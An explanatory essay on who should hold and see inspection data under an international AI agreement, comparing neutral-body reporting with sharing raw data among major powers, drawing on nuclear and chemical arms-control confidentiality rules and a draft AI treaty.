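# Who Holds and Who Sees Inspection Data Under an AI Agreement

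## What inspectors of AI would collect, and why its custody is disputed

An agreement between states to limit or monitor the development of artificial intelligence would need verification, a process by which each member can judge whether the others comply. Companies and governments would declare what they train and where, and inspectors would copy logs, take readings, run tests and interview staff. The declarations and the material inspectors collect are together called inspection data, and much of it is sensitive. The state or company under inspection (the inspected party) has commercial and military reasons to keep it from rivals, but the rivals want to see enough of it to be sure that they are not the only ones keeping the rules.

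Proposals differ over whether an international inspecting body, the main powers, or the inspected party should hold the records. They also differ over whether a neutral body may share information with one member and withhold it from another. The proposals are still drafts, so most evidence on how custody works in practice comes from nuclear and chemical arms control and from audits of AI companies.

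### The records

Developers produce a large AI model in a training run, during which thousands of specialised chips adjust the model's numerical parameters over weeks or months. Anyone who copies the parameters has the model. During the run, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model. The run also leaves traces in chip logs, electricity use, network traffic and the memories of staff.

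| Record | What an inspector can learn | What a rival could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations of training runs | Size, date and place of each run | The pace of the programme and the computing behind each model |
| Training code | Whether the actual run matches the declared one | The training method, including tricks that get a stronger model from the same computing |
| Training data | Whether the material fits the declared purpose | Data to reuse, and a view of what the developer has been able to collect |
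| Model checkpoints | Whether training went as declared, by repeating a stretch of it and comparing | The model itself, ready to run or to train further |
| Chip-use logs | How many hours each chip worked, and on whose jobs | Total capacity, and how much of it serves military or commercial users |
| Power and network readings | A cross-check on the logs, since busy chips draw power and exchange traffic | The layout of the site and its weak points |
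| Test results | What a model can do | The model's strengths, its flaws, and ways around its safeguards |
| Interviews with staff | Explanations of gaps, hints of undeclared work | Know-how, and the names of people worth recruiting |

Inspectors could not rely on the less sensitive items alone. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) surveys evidence from personnel, chips, electrical equipment and tests of models, and concludes that each tool has weaknesses that only a combination can cover. For example, the paper notes that an outsider with plentiful data on how hardware is running, such as chip-use logs, still has great difficulty telling one kind of work from another, even when nobody is trying to hide anything. An inspector who wants to know what the chips were doing will therefore soon ask for code and checkpoints.

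Even a list of chip locations can be too sensitive to disclose. Harack and colleagues point out that visiting data centres to count the chips and compare them with their declared locations would be very useful to an inspector, but that a military that sees those chips as part of its strength will not want a rival to know where they all are.

### Transparency against security

Rivals in arms control have faced this problem for a century. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states seldom agree to limit their weapons, even when both would save money, because monitoring good enough to show compliance may also expose what the inspected side needs to protect. Coe and Vaynman found the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a state can always dispel that fear by letting the other side inspect it.

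They set this out in a model with two states, one that may arm and one that monitors. In each period the arming state can pay a cost k for a chance λ of obtaining a new weapon. Success becomes known at once. If the attempt fails, the monitoring state detects it with probability τ. The arming state can be trusted to comply only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

S is the value the deal saves by sparing both sides an arms race or a war, and the most the monitoring state can offer as a reward for compliance. G is the arming state's gain from having the weapon, relative to the punishment it would otherwise suffer, and δ discounts the future. The left side is what a cheating state expects to lose, and the right side is its temptation to cheat. A weapon that is quicker to build or more decisive requires a higher τ. Coe and Vaynman call the minimum τ the transparency requirement.

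Security sets a maximum on transparency. Above it, the monitoring state learns so much about the other's bases and weaknesses that it would do better to attack, or to build up its own arms, than to keep the deal. The arming state foresees this and refuses to open up that far. A deal is possible only when the minimum transparency that monitoring requires is below this maximum. If monitoring revealed nothing that threatened the arming state's security, the states in the model would always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat, and monitoring would not need to be perfect.

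The historical cases fit this trade-off reasonably well. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections, because it expected the United States to use what inspectors saw to help overthrow the regime. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed how weak its forces were. The most successful limits of that period covered large warships, which the powers could count by espionage. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered arms that each superpower could watch from outside. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. The figure measures how much history the cases span, not the share of failed talks that the trade-off caused. Other factors also matter. According to New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's later book,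 *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), uncertainty from domestic political change can make arms control possible.

AI makes the trade-off harsher, chiefly because of what an inspector could carry away. An inspector at a missile base could leave with information about the missiles, but someone who copies a checkpoint has the AI model itself and can run it on other chips. The owner's copy remains intact, so the owner may never notice the theft. Training methods can also be copied, and a cap on computing makes them more valuable because the side that gets more ability out of each permitted operation is ahead. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the arming state can protect itself by shutting inspectors out again, but doing so would not recover a copied AI model.

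They also expect the trade-off to be severe where the restricted activity resembles ordinary civilian work and where other secrets are kept in the same place. A data centre can meet both conditions, since the same chips may serve a bank in the morning and an intelligence agency in the afternoon. States also cannot rely on watching from outside, as they did with warships. Satellites and spies may reveal the broad outline of a rival's investment in chips and power, but Harack and colleagues conclude that these unilateral methods cannot reliably verify rules on how AI is trained.

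The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where much of that work originated, notes that a verification scheme that would be reasonable for aggregate road-traffic patterns is impractical for state secrets or the Coca-Cola formula. Harack and colleagues nevertheless judge that states could verify rules on data-centre computing after about five years of serious effort, though not today, partly because a mechanism that revealed only compliance might face no trade-off between verification and secrecy. Baker (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, also holds that confident verification depends on significant further research progress. An agreement signed before that research is finished would have to rely much more on rules about who may hold and see inspection data.

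### The missing chip-hours

An invented case makes the choices concrete. States A and B have banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations (an operation is one step of arithmetic) and require a report of every run above 10²², thresholds that also appear in a draft treaty. A declares a site with 10,000 chips. Over 30 days those chips supply

10,000 × 24 × 30 = 7.2 million chip-hours.

A's logs account for 92 per cent of them. The other 8 per cent, or 576,000 chip-hours, are missing. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the missing hours could have held

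576,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 8.3 × 10²³ operations.

That is about 83 times the reporting threshold and 17 per cent below the level at which runs are banned. The gap was therefore large enough for A to hide a run that it had a duty to report, but too small for a banned run.

The reasoning works because the supply of chip-hours is finite. Harack and colleagues observe that the more of a known stock of computing the declared activities use, the less can remain for undeclared ones. But the two rules require logs of very different completeness. A banned run would take about 694,000 chip-hours, or 9.6 per cent of the month's chip-hours, so logs that cover 92 per cent are just good enough to rule one out. A reportable run would take about 6,900 chip-hours, so the logs would have to cover 99.9 per cent to rule one out, and ordinary hardware faults could easily leave a larger gap.

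The finding that the missing hours were too few for a banned run depends on assumptions. At 4.8 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which better code might achieve, the same hours would be enough. The same gap in each of two months would allow 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations, enough for a banned run spread over both. A might also have used the missing hours to extend a run that it declared at a lower figure, or it might own chips that it never declared.

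A may have done nothing wrong. A logging server may have crashed, a batch of chips may have failed, or A's military may have used the missing hours for permitted work that it does not want to describe. From the logs alone, inspectors could only call the gap unexplained. They would next want power readings for those hours, then checkpoints and code from the runs before and after the gap, then interviews with the operators. Most of these steps would expose more of what A most wants to protect.

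### Who should learn of the gap

Arguments over who "gets" the data usually run together four decisions that an agreement could make separately.

Whoever stores the logs has custody of them, meaning physical or technical control, but custody does not in itself give a right to read them. The logs could, for example, sit on A's territory in a store that neither A nor the inspectors can open alone. An agreement must therefore specify who may read them and in how much detail. An inspector might see hourly totals but not users' names. Someone must also decide whether 576,000 missing hours count as compliant, unexplained or in violation. The inspecting body's engineers, a council of member states or B's own intelligence analysts could make this finding, and they might disagree. Finally, someone must decide whom to tell and in how much detail. Informing only some members, or passing on only part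 of a record, is called selective disclosure.

Many combinations are possible. A might store the logs, inspectors might read them on site, the body might judge the gap unexplained, and B might receive only that finding. But these decisions stay separate only as long as nobody hands over a full copy of the logs. Once B has one, it can read the logs as often as it likes, reach its own finding and tell anyone, regardless of the agreement's terms.

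B has a strong claim to hear of the gap. If A is running something in secret, a warning after one month is far more useful than one after six, when the run may be over. But a warning that includes the figures also reveals A's capacity and how reliably its site works. And if the cause turns out to be a crashed server, B may already have responded with an unreported run of its own. Asking A first gives it a chance to offer an innocent explanation, but also time to prepare a false one. If the body keeps quiet while B's satellites or spies pick up signs of the same activity, B will have reason to doubt the body's other reports.

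The literature on verification has mostly left these choices for later. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) leaves for future work the questions of what powers an international institution should have, how it should make core decisions and handle possible violations, and how power should be distributed between nations.

### What governments have agreed so far

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but the talks are still some way from anything that would generate inspection data. The two countries held a first dialogue on AI within their trade negotiations in September 2026, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Days later, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, both governments announced a standing dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a bilateral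 channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' texts side by side. The texts differ mainly in vocabulary, with the White House writing "super intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI". Both governments planned another exchange no later than November.

The United States and China were still setting up the channel that month. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports a speech in which the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the channel was meant to let either country promptly warn the other of a serious incident. He also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, which are much less sensitive than the test results.

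Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. Bessent described a further understanding that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding, and also quotes Trump's opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Neither KJZZ nor AsiaOne reports a separate session of the dialogue at Shenzhen.

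An incident channel raises one of the four questions, whom to tell, but lets the state that had the incident decide the answer. The announced terms do not give inspectors access to a data centre or require either side to keep a log for the other. As far as the public record shows, no government has yet signed an AI agreement that does either.

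## The view that a neutral body should hold the data and report only findings

In the invented case, B wants to know what A's chips were doing, and A does not want B to look. A neutral body could look on B's behalf. Its inspectors would read A's logs, code and checkpoints, keep the records they needed, and tell B only their findings. The treaty systems for nuclear material and chemical weapons already work broadly this way, and at least one draft AI treaty follows them.

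### Why states might accept it

Coe and Vaynman's trade-off arises because the monitoring state is also a rival of the state it inspects. If a neutral body holds the data instead, inspectors can look closely enough to find a hidden training run while B learns only whether they found one. A can then allow much closer inspection than it would accept from B. A neutral body would do what Harack and colleagues hoped a technical mechanism might do, and states have built such bodies before.

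Nuclear inspection offers some evidence that promises of secrecy help inspectors get access. In the 1990s the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sought more information from states, access to more places and the right to take environmental samples. An IAEA record of the debate shows that the Board of Governors, the council of member states that directs the agency, agreed that these powers would help inspectors find undeclared activities but wanted strict confidentiality rules to go with them. According to a letter from Iran to the agency, the IAEA's *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021), the Board endorsed a confidentiality regime in March 1997, and the committee that drafted the new powers had assumed that the regime would take effect no later than the powers themselves. Governments negotiated the powers and the confidentiality rules together, though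 they might have accepted the powers without the rules.

Companies have a similar interest. When an American nuclear operator raises concerns about commercial secrets, the US regulator, the NRC, weighs them against the country's promise to cooperate with the IAEA. It also considers the IAEA's own duty to protect secrets. An AI developer might likewise find it easier to open its records to a body with such a duty than to a foreign government.

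The other main argument, made by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), is that a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. If B's own agents reported a hidden run, A could call the report propaganda, and other members would have trouble telling who was right. They add that mutual inspection becomes hard to coordinate as membership grows. Twenty states that all inspected one another would form 190 pairs.

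### Who sees nuclear records

The IAEA's checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons are called safeguards. Rockwood (2013), in *Legal Framework for IAEA Safeguards*, stresses that a state must consent to safeguards, usually by signing a separate agreement, and that joining the agency does not count as consent. The agreement's terms determine who sees what. States without nuclear weapons that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty use a common template, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153.

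Paragraph 5 of the template starts from a general ban. The agency may not publish what it learns under the agreement or pass it to any state, organisation or person. The exceptions are narrow:

- The Board may receive specific information about a state, but only as far as the agency needs this to do its job. The state's consent is not necessary.
- Staff may receive it if their safeguards duties require it, within the same limit.
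- The public may receive only summaries of the nuclear material under safeguards, and only if the Board so decides and the states directly concerned agree.

An inspected state can therefore block publication, but it cannot stop the staff from informing the Board, whose members are governments. The Statute of the IAEA, its founding treaty, sets aside seats for the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology. On an AI equivalent, the United States and China would presumably both have seats, and each could read whatever the staff sent to the board about the other. How well the system kept one state's secrets from another would depend largely on how much detail the staff put in their reports.

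The template also limits what information the agency receives. Under paragraph 8, inspectors may ask only for the minimum information they need, and a state can require them to examine especially sensitive design information on its own premises. The agency then keeps no copy, as long as the information remains available for further examination. A developer could use the same arrangement for training code. Under paragraph 9, the state may also object to individual inspectors, although the Board can intervene if repeated refusals impede inspections.

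Article VII.F of the Statute bars the Director General and staff from taking instructions from any outside source or disclosing industrial secrets and other confidential information they learn through their work. Member states promise not to try to influence them. The secrecy duty is subject to the staff's responsibilities to the agency, so an inspector cannot cite it to justify hiding a violation from superiors.

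The Model Additional Protocol gave the agency wider powers in the 1990s (reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). Article 15 obliges the agency to maintain a "stringent regime" against disclosure. The regime must include principles for handling confidential information, conditions of employment for staff, and procedures for actual or alleged breaches. The Board approves the regime and reviews it periodically, so member states control the confidentiality rules even when they cannot read the records.

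Other articles of the Protocol let the inspected state explain any inconsistency inspectors find before the agency draws a conclusion. The agency must also give the state this chance before asking for access, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. The state can request managed access, in which inspectors could, for example, enter a building but not see certain equipment. Such arrangements must not prevent the agency from reaching a credible conclusion. Under Article 10, the agency tells the state within 60 days what it did, sends the results of any query within 30 days of establishing them, and reports its overall conclusions once a year. The article does not provide for sending any of these reports to rivals.

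Rivals do hear about violations. Article XII.C of the Statute lays down the route:

1. Inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General.
2. The Director General passes the report to the Board.
3. If the Board finds that a violation has occurred, it calls on the state to remedy it at once.
4. The Board reports the violation to all members, the UN Security Council and the UN General Assembly.

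If the state does not correct the violation within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off assistance and demand the return of materials. The agency can also suspend a persistent violator's membership rights. On paper, neither the Director General nor the Board may conceal a violation, but they have more discretion over whether something counts as one. Under paragraph 19 of INFCIRC/153, the Board can report a state to the Security Council without finding a violation, if it finds that the agency is "not able to verify" that no diversion has taken place. The Board must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it.

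This system leaves outsiders with little to examine. The National Security Archive's *International Atomic Energy Agency Lacks Transparency, Observers and Researchers Say* quotes a proposal to release most Board papers after two years. Even that proposal made an exception for the annual report on how safeguards had worked.

### Who sees chemical weapons records

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members more information. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the convention's inspections under secrecy rules in the *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, or Confidentiality Annex.

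The state that supplied the information in a record, and to which it refers, can designate the record as confidential. The OPCW's Director-General can also do so if disclosure could reasonably damage that state or the working of the Convention. The organisation classifies confidential records at three levels: restricted, protected and highly protected. OPCW (2008) guidance matches the care a document receives to its level, and both member states and the organisation must protect it. OPCW (2017) rules cover classification, release and breaches in more detail.

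Other governments may receive a record even if it is classified. Under the Annex, every member routinely receives the data it needs to be assured that the others comply. This includes their initial and annual declarations and general reports on the results of verification. Members must handle what they receive according to its classification and, if asked, explain how they do so. Under an AI agreement with the same rule, B would receive A's declaration of a site with 10,000 chips. That would help B judge later findings, but A's military might object.

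The OPCW stores confidential records securely at its own premises, but plans and photographs that inspectors need only for one site may stay locked up at that site. Inspectors must take away as little as possible and must not record anything they happen to notice that is unrelated to the Convention. Where practical, the staff store data in a form that does not directly identify the facility. An inspection report may contain only facts relevant to compliance. If necessary, the staff put these facts in a less sensitive form before the report goes to anyone outside the secretariat and the inspected state.

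Employees of the organisation may see confidential information only if they need to know it. Each job description specifies which confidential information, if any, the employee may see, and the organisation gives a state at least 30 days' notice before clearing an employee to see information about that state's activities. Employees sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it.

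The Director-General must promptly open an investigation if he or she sees sufficient signs of a breach or if a member state alleges one. Staff who broke the rules face disciplinary measures, and in serious cases the Director-General can waive their immunity so that national courts can try them. The organisation itself is not liable. The Annex provides for a commission to settle disputes over breaches that involve both a member state and the organisation. According to the OPCW's *Operating Procedures of the Confidentiality Commission* (1997), the conference of member states appointed 20 people to the commission that year.

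These penalties would protect an AI developer less than a chemical manufacturer. A court can punish an inspector who copies a checkpoint, but the developer couldn't recover the copy or claim compensation from a body with the OPCW's exemption. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also point out that inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An AI inspector's most likely next employer would therefore be a competitor of a company they had inspected. Earlier inspection bodies have also had problems with leaks and misuse by inspectors.

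### The draft on the book's website

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, calls for a halt to the development of superhuman AI. The book's website carries a draft treaty with a neutral inspecting body called the ISIA. The treaty's inspection rules are in *Article X*. A division of the ISIA collects tips from whistleblowers and intelligence from member states, and must protect the commercial, industrial, security and state secrets it learns.

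Any member may request a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of a suspected site. The Executive Council can also propose one based on the division's analysis. A majority of the council must approve the inspection, and the host country must then open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The inspected country and the requesting country must both approve the inspectors. A country need not accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year unless the council votes to change the limit.

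The main secrecy rule, a single sentence, requires inspectors to take "absolute care" to protect the inspected state's sensitive information and to pass to the Executive Council only what is pertinent to the treaty. It resembles the OPCW's rule on inspection reports but lacks the system that supports that rule. *Article X* does not specify who decides what is pertinent, how inspectors should store the information they don't pass on, or whether the country that asked for the inspection may see more than the council does. It makes disclosing a whistleblower's identity without authorisation a violation of the treaty, but sets no penalty for disclosing a company's code.

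Negotiators could fill these gaps with rules from the Confidentiality Annex. Deciding how much information the council needs in order to act would be harder. Its members may not be willing to accuse a powerful country if inspectors pass on too little, but if the council consists of governments, as the OPCW's does, rivals will get the secrets anyway when inspectors pass on too much. A later draft gives two powers all the data, which removes the need to choose.

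### How often states have used neutral inspectors

The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University keeps a database of arms control agreements from 1959 to 2015. Andersson Sundén and colleagues used it to compare inspection models at a two-day research event in April 2026. They report that the parties inspect each other in 95 per cent of bilateral treaties, while inspectors come from an institution in 4.9 per cent. Multilateral treaties use institutional inspectors 47.4 per cent of the time. They conclude that there is strong precedent for using institutional inspectors in a multilateral AI treaty.

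The figures count mechanisms for checking compliance, and one treaty can contain several. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database has 99 mechanisms. Of these, 61 are bilateral, and the parties inspect each other in 58 of those. The percentages imply that institutions carry out 18 of the 38 multilateral mechanisms and the parties carry out the other 20, so even multilateral agreements have used mutual inspection slightly more often. The teams also differ on whether the mechanisms come from 31 agreements or 33.

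Institutions have a larger role where relations are hostile. Chennery and colleagues found that institutions carry out 9 of the 13 challenge mechanisms but only 21 per cent of all mechanisms, and they take this as a sign that institutional credibility matters. Thirteen cases are few, however, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that states have tended not to request challenge inspections of a violator backed by a great power. They therefore want anomalies in computing data to trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation.

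The data cannot show that neutral inspectors made states more willing to sign, because they cover only agreements that states reached, not negotiations that failed. The number of parties may explain the choice of inspector better than any concern about secrecy. The two teams' figures also do not show who could read the results, because both teams count an institution that sends its members full reports the same as one that sends a one-word verdict.

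For an agreement between only the United States and China, precedent supports mutual inspection. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and checked the trucks that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. But the inspectors could do much of their work at the gate because missiles are large and have to leave the factory. An inspector at the gate of a data centre would learn almost nothing about what ran inside. The bilateral precedents therefore become less useful as a guide the closer an inspector has to get to code and checkpoints.

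### Trusting an analysis one cannot check

A party that is told only "compliant" has to trust an analysis it cannot repeat. The inspectors may have missed something, or the head of the body may have softened the report under pressure. Coe and Vaynman's model shows how much this could matter. Suppose a deal needs a 60 per cent chance of detecting cheating, and neutral inspectors with full access would catch a hidden run 90 per cent of the time. If B believes the body would report such a discovery with probability q, B's estimate of the chance of detection is 0.9q, so B will accept the deal only if q is at least two-thirds. If B thinks the body would stay silent half the time, even inspectors who were certain to catch a hidden run would raise that estimate to only 50 per cent, which is still too low.

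The precedents suggest several ways to raise B's confidence without showing it A's records. One is for the neutral body to report more than a verdict. Under paragraph 30 of INFCIRC/153, the technical conclusion of the IAEA's work is a statement of how much material is unaccounted for over a given period, with the limits of accuracy, so a reader can judge whether the amount is alarming. B could also compare the finding with other evidence. The chemical weapons rules would give it A's declarations, and *Article X* protects its right to watch A with satellites and other national means, banning both interference with that monitoring and concealment. Those bans would be new for a treaty with many members. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that all ten clauses against interference in the database, and all seven against concealment, are in bilateral agreements.

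B also has some direct knowledge of the inspectors, because they visit its own sites. If a batch of B's chips fails and nobody asks about the resulting gap in the logs, B learns something about how carefully the body works. When B has requested an inspection, it can approve or reject the inspectors under *Article X*. B can also help write the method of analysis and run it on its own data, even though it never sees A's.

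These answers work best when the finding rests on counting. Arithmetic can show whether logs account for 92 per cent of a site's chip-hours, and B can check the method in advance. Many questions about AI require judgement. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that a chemical inspector can ask whether a banned substance is present, while an AI inspector may have to ask whether a capability is dangerous. They also expect inspection methods to need constant revision because AI changes on cycles of 6 to 24 months. A method that B approved last year may no longer be in use. The objection is therefore much stronger against a finding that a model is safe than against a finding that no large run took place.

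A more detailed finding also exposes more of the inspected party's information. In its 2021 letter, Iran complained that the Director General's reports to the Board, and the accompanying informal technical briefings, contain more detail than the IAEA's duties require. Iran had an obvious interest in saying so, but its complaint shows how hard it is to separate findings from data, since a government that must decide whether to act on a finding will want the evidence behind it. The agency has also drawn criticism for disclosing too little, because it kept some of its arrangements with Iran confidential from other members.

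### The missing chip-hours under this rule

Suppose the inspecting body finds the 576,000 missing chip-hours and, following the nuclear rules, asks A for an explanation before drawing any conclusion. A points to a crashed server, and power readings show that the chips were idle. The body closes the matter without separately notifying B. A's secrets are safe, and B has no false alarm to respond to.

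If A cannot explain the gap, the body cannot conclude either that A complied or that A violated the agreement. It can accurately report only that it is unable to verify compliance, which is the finding described in paragraph 19. The body reports this to the governing board, and B learns of it if B has a seat there.

A nuclear-style report would also give the size of the gap and the margin of error. If the body can measure the site's chip-hours to within 1 per cent of the total, or 72,000, the gap is between 504,000 and 648,000 chip-hours. At the assumed chip speed, even the upper figure allows only 9.3 × 10²³ operations, too few for a banned run. But if the report also gives the gap as 8 per cent of the total, B can divide to find A's capacity. The body could protect that figure by reporting only that the gap is large enough for a reportable run and, at a stated chip speed, too small for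 a banned one.

The nuclear timetable would be too slow. If chip-hours kept disappearing at the same rate, the total would be enough for a banned run about six days into the next month. A body that gave A several weeks to reply could still be waiting when such a run ended. An AI agreement would need a deadline of days for A's answer, and a rule that the matter goes to the board if A misses it. The 24-hour access rule in *Article X* would help, but the 24 hours start only after a majority of the Executive Council votes for an inspection.

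The rule would be most useful if A's military had used the hours. INFCIRC/153 lets a state withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for a permitted military purpose, such as fuel for submarines. The state tells the agency how much material is involved, but need not reveal anything classified about its use. The same exemption would be dangerous for computing. Nuclear material comes back under safeguards when it returns to peaceful use, but chip-hours can't be recovered once used, and they may have produced a model that nobody has inspected. Someone would therefore have to check what the military did. A would almost certainly refuse to let B do this, but it might let a few neutral engineers examine the records on its own premises and confirm to B that the work was permitted, without revealing what it was.

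## The view that the main powers should receive everything

When a neutral engineer assures B that A's military used the missing hours for permitted work, B must rely on that engineer's judgement for its security. If the engineer is wrong, A may already have a much stronger model, and B will have held back for nothing. The inspecting body could instead collect the evidence and give all of it to the main powers, whose own analysts would decide what it means. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted a detailed rule of this kind. MIRI is an American research organisation that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task.

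### Why a power would want the raw evidence

A body that filters evidence can hide a violation. In the earlier example, inspectors who caught 90 per cent of hidden runs but reported only half of them would give B a 45 per cent chance of learning of one, when the deal needed 60. Suppose the body also sends B everything it collects, and B's analysts find a fraction r of the runs that the body fails to report. B's chance of learning of a hidden run is then

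0.45 + 0.55r

This reaches 60 per cent when r is about 27 per cent. B's analysts can be far less skilled than the inspectors and still make the deal acceptable. But they will not help if A has forged the logs well enough to fool everyone, because they and the inspectors would be reading the same forged logs.

B also has evidence that it would never show to an international body. An inspector may take a two-hour gap in a log for a fault, while an analyst who has intercepted a message about that night may read it differently. In the MIRI draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) expect national intelligence to supplement and check the inspecting body's work. They note that no treaty has given such a body an intelligence service good enough to reassure states by itself. If so, only the powers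 can combine inspection data with secret intelligence.

A finding could also lead to an attack. Article XII of the agreement allows a state to sabotage or bomb a data centre, as a last resort, if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence there. Both a government considering such an attack and a government trying to dissuade it would want more than a one-word verdict.

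### A technical body that may not filter

The agreement assigns monitoring to a Coalition Technical Body (CTB). An Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China, appoints the CTB's head and can veto its decisions. The council acts only by consensus. Article X(4) commits both countries to running their own verification efforts and obliges the CTB to support those efforts with all the information it "receives or generates", including declarations, monitoring data, inspection results and registers of chips. The CTB may not filter this information or withhold any of it from either country.

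This text revises the draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Aaron Scher presented an earlier version in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, shortly before the book came out in September 2025, and warned that the content might change. The website draft was online by the middle of that month, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) dates the revision to November 2025. The website draft had a council of 15 and a conference in which every member had a vote, as *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* sets out. The revision dropped the conference, cut the council to two and added the duty to share everything, which is not in the website's *Article X*.

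Scher and colleagues explain in the notes to the articles that they believe the United States and China will insist on verification based on their own analysis. Their design aims to provide this while limiting the two countries' autonomy as little as possible and without hampering the intelligence work they already do. It gives the CTB only the functions that have to be centralized, such as maintaining and clarifying the limits on AI work.

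### Where the clauses conflict

Article IV, which covers training runs above 10²² operations, contains the most careful protections. Before a run starts, the developer must report all its training code and data. CTB staff may examine them only under supervision, on site or through a secure system, with a log of access and safeguards against copying. Inspectors may not take data or storage devices out of the building.

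These limits are compatible with Article X(4), since the CTB cannot pass on what it never received. But they do more to prevent a developer's information from being copied than from being read. Article IV requires inspectors representing the United States and China to approve each run in writing at the site, after checking that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. A Chinese official would therefore read an American company's training code before each run, and an American official would do the same in China. The CTB must also share what it learns about declared runs with both governments.

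The articles conflict directly over checkpoints. Article IV(2)(d) requires the developer to give the CTB checkpoints on request, including the finished model. Article XIII(2) denies parties access to models they did not train unless the owner grants it. But once the CTB has received a checkpoint, Article X(4) requires it to give the checkpoint to both powers. A lawyer could plausibly argue that the specific rule about models overrides the general rule about information, but a developer that stands to lose the model itself would want the text to say so.

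Article XIII(2) also allows the CTB to give officials a summary of its test results. MIRI describes the details as secret by default, although the CTB's Director-General may release them to reduce the risk of human extinction. But Article X(4) would require the CTB to send the US and Chinese governments the full results, because the CTB generates them. The two clauses are consistent only if the summaries are for officials outside those two governments.

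Under Article IX, which covers checks on banned research such as interviews with scientists, reports to the Executive Council will keep as much sensitive information confidential as possible. This protects very little on a council of two, since American and Chinese officials would conduct the interviews and their governments could obtain whatever notes the CTB held. The website's *Article IX* has the same provision, but there it shielded secrets from a council of 15 governments, and the international agency supplied the auditors placed inside companies. In the revision, the two powers supply the auditors. The provision seems to have been carried over from the earlier design, where it protected more.

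The conflict is most dangerous for informants. Article X(2) tells the CTB to protect the identity of whistleblowers and to disclose it only when strictly necessary. Suppose a Chinese engineer reports a hidden training run in China. Because the report is relevant to compliance, Article X(4) requires the CTB to send it to the Chinese government. Even if the report doesn't name the engineer, the government might be able to work out who wrote it. The same requirement would discourage governments from sharing intelligence. If the United States gave the CTB an intercept about a Chinese site, the CTB would have to show it to China.

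Scher and colleagues themselves recommend a rule that would prevent this. In their notes on Article IX, they point to originator control, under which an agency that receives intelligence may not pass it on without the supplier's consent. In their notes on Article X, they say that states must be able to trust the CTB with their secrets, and they cite the IAEA's duty to protect confidential information. That duty generally applies towards other governments too, so a body cannot follow the IAEA's model and also share everything with two of them.

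Negotiators could make most of the text consistent by restricting what the CTB collects and leaving the duty to share unchanged. The draft already does this in part. Code can stay at the training site, and Article VII(5) allows more automated monitoring and less physical access at sensitive facilities. Inspectors in a challenge inspection may pass on only pertinent information. Whistleblowers' reports and foreign intelligence would still need an explicit exception to the duty to share, because the CTB must receive them to use them.

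### What other members would see

Members other than the United States and China have no matching right to the data. Each must give the CTB a register of every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. The register lists locations, quantities and, where available, serial numbers, and members must update it at least every 90 days. The CTB passes all of this to the two powers, so a country such as France would disclose its chips to both without any guarantee of seeing theirs.

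The text does give other members some information. Article X describes the CTB as a central point for sharing it but does not specify what members should get. The council can invite selected members to its discussions and show them sensitive material, and it must provide "appropriate" information when a member raises a dispute. Members also have representatives in the division that defines banned research. But the two powers decide how much of the important evidence anyone else sees.

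### What the United States and Russia exchanged

The nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow are the closest precedent for two rivals examining each other's raw data. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START I, took effect in 1994, and New START followed in 2011. Under both treaties, each side declared its forces, notified the other of changes and received the other's inspectors. Each government judged the results itself, as neither treaty created an international inspectorate.

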